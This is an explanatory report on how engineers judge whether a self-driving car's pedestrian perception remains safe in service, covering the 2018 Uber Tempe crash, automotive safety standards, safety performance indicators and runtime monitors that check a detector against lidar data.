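# Judging whether a self-driving car's perception is fit for use while it is on the road

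## How a car overlooks a pedestrian, and what can be judged in use

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving within stated limits, without human supervision. Waymo's robotaxis use one in several American cities. Its perception component is the part of the software, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into a list of the objects around the car, each with a position and a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". Engineers train this network on examples instead of writing rules for it, and testing beforehand cannot find all of its errors, so some are discovered only in traffic. Engineers, standards bodies, manufacturers and regulators disagree about how to judge, from a car's behaviour in traffic, whether its perception is still good enough to keep people safe. The answer depends largely on what goes wrong when a car overlooks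 someone.

### From the sensor to the brake

A car goes through several processing steps before it slows down for a person stepping off the kerb, and it can miss her at any of them.

Perception begins with the car's sensors. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a test car that Uber ran in Arizona in 2018. The report is by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. The lidar had a range of over 100 metres. Even with that much equipment, a tall parked vehicle can hide a child until the last moment. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica struck a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, leaving her with minor injuries.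 *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6. If Waymo is right, the car hit her even though its detector made no error.

Once the sensors have picked up some trace of a person, the network proposes boxes around what may be people or vehicles and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Where two boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the higher-scoring one, assuming that both show the same object. Either rule can discard the box around a real person. A child half behind a hedge may score just under the threshold, and when two people walk shoulder to shoulder, the software may mistake one for a duplicate of the other.

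Classification attaches a label to each box. Tracking links detections from successive moments into one object with a speed and a heading. If that link fails, the system treats the person as a new object with no history. Prediction extends the track into the future, relying partly on the class, because cars and bicycles mostly follow lanes. The planner then compares the predicted paths with the car's own and determines whether to steer or brake. A wrong class can therefore be as harmful as a missing box, though its effect comes at a later stage. Even a sound prediction is of little use if the braking rules keep the car from acting on it.

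### What counts as a missed detection

A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that the perception component does not report. To count such misses engineers need ground truth, the correct answer for each image, which usually means boxes that people have drawn. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, use the customary test, the intersection over union (IoU) of the labelled box G and the reported box D:

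$$\mathrm{IoU}(G, D) = \frac{|G \cap D|}{|G \cup D|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A pedestrian counts as found if a reported box above the confidence threshold has an IoU of more than 0.5 with her label and doesn't match another pedestrian's label better. Otherwise she is a false negative.

Suppose the pedestrian's label is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network predicts a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and the pedestrian counts as detected. If the predicted box were another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU would drop to 2,000 over 6,000, or about 0.33. The pedestrian would then count as missed and the box as a false positive, although a planner might well have braked for it.

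What counts as a miss is partly a convention, and other researchers use different rules. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), a study of missed objects in lidar data, accepts a detection if its class is correct and its centre lies within three metres of the true one, measured along the ground. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) requires a position within 50 centimetres of the true one. A correctly classified pedestrian whom the software places one metre from where she stands would count as detected under the first rule but missed under the second, so a miss rate can't be interpreted without its matching rule.

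Yatbaz and colleagues found that CenterPoint, an established research detector, missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 test frames (15.25%) under their three-metre rule. They counted only road users in the corridor that matters most to the car, up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. The result suggests that single-frame misses can be quite common, but it does not estimate what a robotaxi misses, because the road users included cars and trucks and the detector had only a single lidar.

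There are no labels on the road to show that the car has missed a pedestrian. The planner receives a list of objects, and a list that omits a pedestrian looks just like the list for a street without her. Confidence scores offer little help because each score is attached to a reported box, and a miss, as Yatbaz and colleagues note, may leave no candidate box at all. A false alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily, which passengers feel and engineers can find in the log, but a miss normally leaves no such trace unless the car hits somebody or comes close.

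Most misses do no harm, but a simple count doesn't separate them from the few that could kill. Distance is the obvious way to do so. Feifel and colleagues argue that missing a pedestrian in a far-off crowd matters less than missing one directly in front of the car. They point out that the usual benchmark excludes people who are small in the image or less than 65% visible, so it may ignore someone standing right in front of the bonnet. They calculate a boundary from the physics of an emergency stop. At 30 km/h, with a low friction coefficient of 0.3, braking takes about 12 metres and 0.4 seconds of processing takes up to 4 more. Adding 2 metres of margin and 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car gives 22 metres, the distance within which a miss may leave the car unable to stop in time.

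The danger also depends on where the person is heading. Someone walking away along the pavement at 15 metres may be in less danger than someone at 40 metres who is about to enter the lane. Gauerhof and colleagues make the crude but cautious assumption that anyone within a metre of a crossing is about to cross. They want the detector to identify such people from 50 metres away, the distance they allow for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h.

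They also set a limit on duration, requiring that the detector miss a given pedestrian in no more than one frame in five. Their camera takes 30 images a second, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Read as an average over one second, the rule permits six misses. Six scattered misses would probably have no effect, but six in a row last a fifth of a second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels more than three metres. A useful requirement has to limit the number of consecutive misses as well as the rate.

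### Tempe, March 2018

The best-documented case of a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of March 18, 2018, the test car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself along North Mill Avenue at about 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) was pushing her bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

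| Seconds before impact | Class in the log | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still, not on the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
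| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency; a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The hold ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | (no change) | The operator turns the wheel |

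The middle column explains much of the right-hand one. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the record of where the object had been. It then assumed by default that an object classed as "other" was standing still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would generally move along the lane. Neither default allowed for Herzberg's movement across the lanes. If the software had classified her steadily as a pedestrian, it might have used her observed speed to predict that she would keep crossing. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

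Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently, so they had the software wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking too abruptly. The operator got no alert when the wait began. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software was designed to alert the operator and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

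Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB named the operator as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and would have had two to four seconds to respond if she had been watching the road. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

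The system registered an object at the pedestrian's position for almost all of the 5.6 seconds between the first radar detection and the impact. However, it did not classify the object consistently, keep a usable history of its movement or predict its path correctly, and at the end it was not permitted to brake. Some coverage wrongly attributed the crash to a failure to see her. The trade publication Transport Topics headlined its report *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*, although the article itself gives the correct radar detection time.

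A matching rule that ignores class would have counted Herzberg as detected, while one that requires the right class, as Yatbaz and colleagues do, would have counted her as a missed pedestrian from beginning to end. A monitor that checked only for objects missing from the car's object list might never have raised an alarm. The car's own fault reporting registered no sensor or system failure on that trip. Uber fell short here of what engineers call safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of the standard ISO 21448. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that has no fault but is not good enough.

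After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified, to account for jaywalking, and to brake without the one-second wait. When the company re-ran the crash in simulation with a September 2018 version of the software, the system recognised the pedestrian at about 88 metres and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a failure it had just studied in detail.

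### Why testing beforehand cannot cover the road

Uber knew its cars would encounter jaywalkers. The cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators met people crossing midblock, and their training included such encounters. But the danger to pedestrians would not have been apparent from the crash statistics. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any.

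Developers limit what they must test by fixing an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Uber's domain covered mapped routes in Tempe at up to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. It did not restrict lighting, so a woman crossing midblock at night was well within it. Such a domain defines the conditions a developer must examine but doesn't list what the car will meet in them. Gauerhof and colleagues choose British roads in daylight for their worked example and, to keep it concrete, assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. That assumption is harmless in an example, but in a deployed car it would reproduce much of the gap in Uber's design.

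Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) say in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that validating the complete operational design domain is impossible because camera images can vary in too many ways. A network that has learned from examples also has no written specification to test against, and it can be wrong with high confidence. The problems they list include defective sensors, fog, sunset, an overturned truck, a dog that fits none of the network's classes, and pedestrians in winter coats when the training images were taken in summer. Any of these can coincide with any other, so a test team can try only a sample of the combinations.

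Some recent problems with cars in service go beyond perception. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco darkened the traffic lights and left clusters of Waymo cars standing at intersections, as Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. The same month Waymo recalled the software of 3,000 vehicles because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. Blad cites a spokesperson for the Austin school district who said that cameras on the buses recorded further violations after the update. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, was investigating whether the recall had worked, as Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Passing a bus may be a planning error rather than a detection error, but a perception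 component could just as easily be released, found faulty and repaired, and then come into doubt again.

### One frame, one drive, a fleet over months

The length of observation determines what can be judged in use. Over one frame or a few in succession, the task is to judge whether the current object list is safe to act on, and any useful response has to come within a second or so. This task falls to a runtime monitor, a function on the vehicle that judges another component's output while driving and can trigger a response such as slowing down. In Tempe, the class flickered between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second, which was a possible warning sign. A monitor tuned to such flickering might have caught it, but nobody knows how often it would also have gone off on the 50,000 uneventful trips.

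Over one drive, the question is whether perception has got worse since the car set out, for example because of dirt on a lens or the onset of rain. There is time for a milder response, such as slowing down or stopping in a safe place. Over months and across a fleet, engineers can collect and evaluate data on how often the component fails and under which conditions, which they call field monitoring. They can then respond with a software update, a narrower operational design domain or a recall. Field monitoring can reveal a weakness that appears once in a hundred thousand kilometres, but it is too slow to protect someone who is on the road now. An engineer can learn very little from a single alarm about whether the rest of the fleet should keep driving.

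"Fitness assessment" is a convenient term for judging from a component's behaviour in operation whether it is still good enough for its safety task. The standards do not define the term, but they impose duties for field monitoring and for measures during operation.

People who work on the problem disagree mainly about where trustworthy evidence comes from, though in practice their answers are often combined. The standards require the manufacturer to retest its pre-release safety argument against what happens in use. Other engineers prefer a separate onboard check that catches the detector's misses, provided that darkness or fog does not make both fail at once. Some neural network researchers look in the detector's own internal signals for signs that it is missing a pedestrian or is about to. Others favour the fleet's record, expecting data from many vehicles over many months to show what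 data from a single car cannot. Some hold that none of this evidence is enough until an authority outside the company can see the results.

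## The standards' view: test the safety argument again in use

Before a self-driving car carries its first passenger, its manufacturer has to persuade someone, possibly only its own management, that the car is safe enough. Its engineers do this with an assurance argument, also called a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence. The top claim might be that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. Narrower claims support it, such as the claim that the perception component detects pedestrians in time, and test results and assumptions support those.

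Many of these claims are predictions about how often people will step into the road, how the detector will perform in weather it has not encountered, and how the car will behave when the detector fails. The people who write safety standards therefore treat operation as a continuation of the test, and use field data to check what the manufacturer claimed at release. On this view, a million uneventful kilometres mean little until someone specifies which claim they test. Waymo's recall, for example, rested on the claim that the repaired software would stop for school buses, and later violations reported in Austin called that claim into question.

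### Faults, weak performance and the argument over both

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers different causes of harm in separate documents. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with faults, such as a broken camera cable or a memory chip that corrupts a number. In the part on the concept phase, ISO excludes the "nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. If the cable and chip work but the network still overlooks a man in a dark coat, ISO 26262 is of little use, because it rests on the assumption that the function is safe as designed.

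ISO 21448 starts from that gap. ISO (2022) concedes that such a blind spot could be called a systematic fault, but treats it separately because the remedies differ. The standard describes a chain of causes. A triggering condition, such as low sun, activates a functional insufficiency, such as a network's weakness with low-contrast images. The component then produces an output insufficiency, here a missing box. If the car then fails to brake, that is hazardous behaviour, and it leads to harm only if someone is in the way and nobody gains control of the situation in time. Field data can contradict the manufacturer's assumptions about each link. For example, low sun may be more common than the engineers assumed, or the tracker may compensate for fewer missing boxes than they hoped.

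ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI components, mainly machine-learned ones. It leaves whole-vehicle hazard analysis to the other standards and focuses on how to build an assurance argument for the AI part. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (April 2025), covers the complete automated driving system at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and at Level 4, where no one has to. It exempts any system that was in operation or under development before its publication, which seems to include most of the robotaxis now on the road.

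The American counterpart is UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety argument and sets out what a good one must address. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal contributor to UL 4600, explains in his *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that it supplies criteria for assessing a safety case without prescribing what the case must look like. Manufacturers can use these documents together. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), a paper published by the engineering society SAE, gives the usual reason for doing so, which is that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 alone do not suffice for Level 3 and above.

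| Document | Edition in force | Where it deals with cars in use |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Part 7: production, operation, service and decommissioning |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Clause 13: topics to observe, evaluating and resolving problems |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Clause 14: measures during operation |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Safety performance indicators |
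| ISO/TS 5083 | First, April 2025 | Clause 9: field monitoring, change management, crashes and incidents |

Clause 13, on the operation phase, is a recent addition to ISO 21448 and was not in the standard's 2019 forerunner. ISO is now revising all four of its documents. In October 2026, the hardware part of a third edition of ISO 26262 was out as a draft, and ISO members were commenting on the software part. Part 7 was still a working draft in June. ISO has also registered a second edition of ISO 21448. The planned successor to ISO/PAS 8800 is a series of full international standards called *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. One part will give general requirements, and later parts will cover particular methods, such as machine learning. ISO registered the part on definitions on 7 October 2026, so the series can't guide anyone yet.

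### The operation clause of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO sells the 172-page ISO/PAS 8800 for 227 Swiss francs, but the contents list, foreword and introduction are free. Clause 14 takes up about nine pages, and its published headings give the order of the steps. An invented example can show what each step might involve. In it, engineers have trained a detector on few pictures of people under umbrellas.

Clause 14 begins with "planning for operation and continuous assurance", where ISO lists the risk that the AI system poses in operation and the safety activities of that phase. For the umbrella case, planning would mean writing down before launch that the argument assumes no extra misses in rain, and deciding which data the cars must keep to test that assumption. These decisions have to be made early because the cars can report only the data they were designed to record. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case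 application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, cites a matching design-stage requirement for developers to identify the AI safety requirements that will support the measures taken in operation.

The next heading is "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument". "Periodic" suggests that engineers review the argument on a schedule rather than waiting for a crash. At each review they would check whether the assumption about umbrellas still holds and, if it doesn't, which claims that depend on it also fail. ISO places this step before data collection, which fits the standards' view that the argument determines which data are worth collecting.

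The measures that follow are meant to keep the system safe in operation and come under two headings. The first, technical safety measures, could include a runtime monitor that slows the car in heavy rain. The second, guidance on safe operation and preventing misuse, is for the people involved, such as the staff who decide whether to send robotaxis out in a storm.

The next step is field data collection, which can fail its purpose if the cars record the wrong moments. If they upload only the moments around hard braking, the engineers will receive many scenes in which an umbrella was detected late and almost none in which one was missed entirely. A random sample of uneventful rainy trips would be more tedious to review but could include some of those misses.

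Field risk evaluation uses the data to estimate risk, which ISO defines as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. If the risk is too high, countermeasures follow, such as driving more slowly in rain or suspending service when it rains.

The last technical heading lists four steps in order: re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. The engineers add umbrella pictures, train the network again, test it, get a new decision to release it and send it to the cars. ISO standards are voluntary, so any duty to involve an authority comes from law. It is difficult to determine how much of the old evidence still applies to the re-trained network. The manufacturer now has new claims, and the cycle returns to the review of the safety argument.

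The sequence is sensible, and much of it resembles how people manage the safety of aircraft or medicines. The hard part is deciding when the evidence is bad enough to overturn a claim, which requires the manufacturer to have committed to something measurable.

### The risk estimate made at release

At release, the manufacturer accepts a residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires field monitoring after release, partly to check whether the manufacturer's estimate of that risk was accurate.

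How the estimate comes about explains why it needs checking. The engineers first set an acceptance criterion, a level of risk that they can defend as reasonable. ISO 21448 lists several ways to defend it, such as showing that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or that it is at least as safe as an accepted system. They then derive a validation target, a test result that would show that the car meets the criterion. In the simplest case the target is a distance to drive without a single hazardous event:

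$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A_H}$$

Here $A_H$ is the highest acceptable rate of harm per kilometre, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that a car that is too dangerous passes the test by luck.

Suppose the manufacturer will accept one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million kilometres, and a 5% chance of passing a system that collides more often than that. The required distance without such a collision is 100 million kilometres multiplied by −ln(0.05), or about 300 million kilometres. A hundred test cars each covering 300 kilometres a day would need 27 years. If a collision occurs, the engineers must start the test again, after modifying the system if the collision was serious enough. They may not keep driving until the average improves, because that would raise the chance of passing an inadequate system by luck.

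Betschinske and colleagues call such targets infeasible for higher levels of automation. They assess ten ways to reduce the required distance, including simulation, statistical methods that use prior knowledge, and routes chosen for their difficulty. All have gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none fully replaces driving on real roads. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. Continental, a supplier of driver assistance systems, funded the work. The company has an interest in shorter tests, so the finding that nothing fully replaces long ones is more credible.

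One of the ten approaches is also useful for monitoring after release. A late or missed detection can happen only if there is something to detect, so the expected rate of the hazardous behaviour splits into two factors:

$$E[\text{late or missed}] = P(\text{late or missed} \mid \text{object present}) \cdot E[\text{object present}]$$

Engineers can estimate each factor separately. If they have 97.5% confidence in each estimate, they can have at least 95% confidence in the product. Because a million encounters with pedestrians take just as long to collect however they are counted, the split saves time only if engineers can obtain encounters faster than in normal driving, for instance by running the current software on recordings from older cars. They must then show that the recordings are representative.

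After release, engineers can use the split to tell which half of the estimate was wrong. If people step in front of the cars twice as often as the engineers assumed, the risk doubles even though the detector works as well as it did in testing. Retraining the detector would then waste time, and the remedy might instead be a different route or a lower speed.

The calculation also assumes that hazardous events occur independently and at a constant rate. That is doubtful for a fleet in which every car runs the same software and one rainstorm affects hundreds of cars at once. Field data can show that the assumption fails, for example if events cluster in one evening instead of being scattered over a year.

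Counting collisions is a slow way to check the safety argument. If the estimated rate of one per 100 million kilometres were correct, a fleet would have about a 2% chance of four or more collisions in that distance, so four would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low. But by then the cars would have hit four people, so the manufacturer needs an earlier sign that its argument is failing.

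### A threshold for each claim

Koopman and UL 4600 provide the safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the assurance argument. A breach of the threshold shows that the claim is false. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), Schubert, Loba and colleagues describe these indicators as a way to "measure" whether a safety case is valid by checking whether its assumptions hold.

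An ordinary performance metric measures how well a system works, and it can improve even as a claim in the safety argument becomes false. Suppose a software update raises the share of pedestrians detected from 96% to 97% because the network now finds more people in the distance, but it detects people close to the car at night later than before. The claim that the car detects pedestrians in time may now be false, and the manufacturer would learn this only from an indicator attached to that claim.

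The following worked example of such an indicator uses invented numbers, but its method follows ISO 21448 as Betschinske and colleagues describe it. The claim is that the car detects pedestrians in its path in time. To make this testable, the engineers define "in time" as early enough for the car to stop before reaching the person. For a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road, the calculation by Feifel and colleagues gives a stopping distance of about 22 metres.

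The indicator is the number of late detections per 100,000 kilometres. A detection is late if a visible pedestrian in the car's path is already within the stopping distance when she first enters the object list and stays there. The car's log records when each pedestrian first appeared on the list, so the computer can pick out possible late detections. People then review the recordings and remove cases where the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, because no detector could have reported her earlier.

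The threshold follows from the risk that the manufacturer accepted. Take again one collision per 100 million kilometres, and suppose that one late detection in a thousand ends in a collision, since most pedestrians stop, step back or are already leaving the lane. The tolerable rate of late detections is then

$$R = \frac{10^{-8}\ \text{per km}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-5}\ \text{per km},$$

or one per 100,000 kilometres.

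A fleet of 500 cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, covers 100,000 kilometres daily. In ten days it should record no more than about ten late detections. A count of 13 gives the engineers little reason for alarm, because a fleet exactly at the threshold would record 13 or more about one time in five. It would record 21 or more only about one time in 600, so a count of 21 means the claim has failed. Testing the claim about collisions directly would take the same fleet more than eight years. The engineers should set the count that will trigger a response before launch, when nobody has a reason to argue about it.

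The breach forces a decision because the top claim of the safety argument has lost one of its supports. Suppose 15 of the 21 late detections happened in rain after dark. The manufacturer can immediately stop operating the cars in those conditions and narrow the claim to what the evidence still supports. It can then repair the detector, test it again and restore the service. It may even conclude that the threshold was too strict, but the breach alone doesn't justify raising it. The manufacturer would need new evidence, for instance that one late detection in ten thousand leads to a collision rather than one in a thousand.

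The one-in-a-thousand figure is the least certain number in the example. It depends on how pedestrians behave and how the planner reacts, and engineers will never see enough collisions to measure it precisely. They could track it with a separate indicator, such as the share of late detections that end with the car less than a metre from the pedestrian.

A more serious weakness is that the indicator counts only pedestrians the car detected late and omits those it never detected. If a software change turned late detections into misses, the indicator would improve. Schubert and colleagues encounter the same problem with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers would naturally want to monitor the probability of a missed detection, but the car cannot measure it directly while driving. The specialists who built the detector may therefore propose proxies, such as the network's estimate of its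 own uncertainty, the time of day, the weather or the car's speed.

A breach is weaker evidence against a safety claim when the indicator is a proxy. Twenty-one confirmed late detections in ten days refute the claim about late detections. High uncertainty on a foggy morning means only that misses have become more likely, provided the proxy still tracks them as it did in testing. The assurance argument therefore needs a further claim, that the proxy does still track misses, and somebody has to keep testing that claim against ground truth.

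### Assurance arguments evaluated while the car drives

A review every few months suits a safety argument written for people to read, but some researchers want the argument itself to respond to data as they arrive. Schubert and colleagues cite two approaches: the dynamic assurance cases of Asaadi and colleagues, which continuously evaluate assurance properties at runtime, and the digital dependability identities described by Reich and colleagues, which link parts of a safety argument to parts of the system. In a car that used such methods, a blocked lidar could automatically invalidate the claim that two sensors cover the crosswalk. Every claim that depends on it would also lose support, and the car could slow to a speed that the remaining evidence supports.

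Testing the safety argument again in use requires each component to supply the right measurements to the others, which is as much an organisational problem as a software one. Schubert and colleagues draw on autotech.agil, a German research project with four prototype vehicles, in which participants often did not know what information the others needed. They propose a process for agreeing on indicators and the interfaces that carry them. Safety engineers start from the claims and derive measurable quantities, specialists start from known failures, and both document their reasons. The researchers assume that companies such as Waymo and Zoox have their own processes, but know of none that is public. Their report addresses how to design such systems and does not establish whether a car that evaluates its own safety argument hits fewer people.

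Outside a research project, the obstacles are more basic. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on an April 2024 seminar that Koopman helped to organise. The participants wanted safety cases that incorporate field data and keep pace with frequent software releases, because manual evaluation is slow and expensive. But safety cases have no standard structure, and specialists disagree about their purpose. Some treat the argument as a model that a computer can use for calculations. Others see it as a way for people to explain risk to one another, and would keep the calculations outside it as evidence.

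The disagreement affects how much of the evaluation can be automated. A computer can detect that an indicator has crossed its threshold and mark the dependent claims as unsupported, but detecting that the argument never mentioned umbrellas is harder to automate. Automatic evaluation is therefore most useful for assumptions that engineers have already written down, and people still have to review odd incidents to find the ones they left out.

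### A process with few numbers

Critics object that the standards prescribe activities and documents but hardly any limits. UL acknowledges that UL 4600 defines neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable risk levels. A manufacturer could follow every step of Clause 14 and still choose a threshold ten times looser than its competitor's. The participants in the 2024 seminar called ISO 21448 "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing the safety of machine learning and wanted metrics robust enough to write into law.

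In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many applications in vehicles, their safety requirements differ so much, and the technology is changing so quickly. Instead, it offers principles from which each project can build its own safety argument. A deeper reason is that ISO 21448 defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", and a committee of engineers has no special authority to make that judgment.

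The seminar report contains a technical version of the same reply. Safety is a property of the whole system, so a "safety metric" for a machine-learned component is, strictly speaking, a contradiction. A detector that misses a pedestrian for half a second may be tolerable in a shuttle at walking pace but lethal in a car at 60 km/h. A standard that set the same permissible miss rate for both would be too strict for the shuttle or too lax for the car.

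Hawkins's worked example for BSI, the British standards body, shows how a project can derive its own numerical requirements for a component that detects stop signs. The safety analysis first sets how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, which gives a permissible probability of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its worst-case braking then determine how soon and how often the component must detect the sign. Hawkins concludes that the component must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres, and locate it to within 1.2 metres of its true position.

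The example supports ISO's reply, since every one of those figures depends on the vehicle. It also shows how easily a project can misapply a number once it has one. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that finds nineteen of twenty signs in every frame and the twentieth in none scores 95%. It passes, but the car drives through one junction in twenty without stopping. Hawkins's original per-sign limit would catch this, so an indicator for the fleet should count missed signs as well as missed frames. His example ends with testing before release, so it offers no model for a threshold in the field.

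ISO has good reason to let each project set its own numbers, but less reason to let a project set them late. A standard could require every manufacturer to fix its indicators, thresholds and responses before the first car enters service, without dictating the values. The ISO group responsible for AI in vehicles seems to accept that more guidance on measurement is needed. In June 2026 it began work on a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and on a companion about applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Technical reports are not binding, so even with a good list of metrics, manufacturers would still set their own limits.

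## The view that a separate check should catch the miss

A threshold on late detections can show after ten days that a fleet's detector is not good enough, but it can't protect a pedestrian whom one car is failing to detect now. Many engineers therefore want a second perception channel on board, with its own software and preferably its own sensors. A runtime monitor compares this channel's evidence with the main detector's object list, and if the two conflict, the car slows down or stops before the cause is known.

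The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in Tempe, was a separate check. It had its own radar and rules for when to brake, so it did not depend on Uber's software deciding whether the pedestrian was a vehicle or a bicycle.

### Why a check can be simpler than a detector

A checker only has to establish that something solid stands where the object list shows empty road, without classifying or tracking it. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) compares this with mathematics, where confirming a result is usually easier than deriving it. It is easier to check that 89 times 97 is 8,633, for example, than to find those two factors.

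A checker can also work without training examples. Lidar pulses bounce off a woman in a carnival costume even if no training image showed anyone like her. Buerkle and colleagues at Intel Labs tested this premise on recorded drives published by the ride-hailing company Lyft. More than 99.8% of the relevant objects had at least three lidar points on them, and the few with none were completely hidden.

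Because the separate check has a smaller task, it can run on the slower processors that manufacturers can certify for safety functions. Engineers can also work out its limits in advance, whereas nobody can derive comparable limits from the weights of a neural network. For example, if neighbouring lidar beams are 0.4 degrees apart, the gap between them at 30 metres is about 21 centimetres. A standing adult at that distance intercepts about eight beams, but a brick may lie between two.

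*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds on this difference by backing a learned detector with an obstacle detector that engineers can verify, so that the car can still avoid a collision when the learned one fails. The name refers to the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a co-author of the paper, described in 2001. In this design, a monitor checks a complex component against a specification and, after a violation, switches control to a simpler and more conservative one (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*). Aviation engineers used a similar arrangement to fit commercial autopilots to small aircraft, because testing the autopilots exhaustively would have taken too much time and money.

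A verified checker's guarantee holds only within its limits. The checker can be guaranteed to detect a standing adult at 30 metres in clear air, but not a brick, and the guarantee is useful only if the car still has room to stop.

### Comparing the object list with lidar returns

An earlier monitor from Intel Labs shows the comparison in its simplest form. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, divide a square of 100 by 100 metres around the car into cells half a metre wide. They discard lidar points from the road surface and from anything high enough to drive under, and assign the rest to cells. Each point raises the probability $P$ that its cell is occupied. Engineers call the resulting map an occupancy grid. For each cell $\zeta$ the monitor computes a conflict score:

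$$\kappa(\zeta) = \min_{o}\,\bigl(1 - c(\zeta, o)\bigr)\,P(\zeta)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the listed object $o$ covers the cell and 0 if it doesn't. The score is 0 if any listed object covers the cell and $P$ if none does. The monitor reports a missed object when the score is above 0.8, so a cell in the middle of the lane with a $P$ of 0.9 and no listed object over it would raise an alarm. The monitor also checks for ghosts, which are listed objects with no supporting lidar points.

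A plausibility check uses only the object list. It calculates an object's acceleration and turning rate from two successive entries and predicts where the object should now be. If a pedestrian seems to accelerate at more than 7 m/s², or is listed far from the predicted position, that indicates an error in the list.

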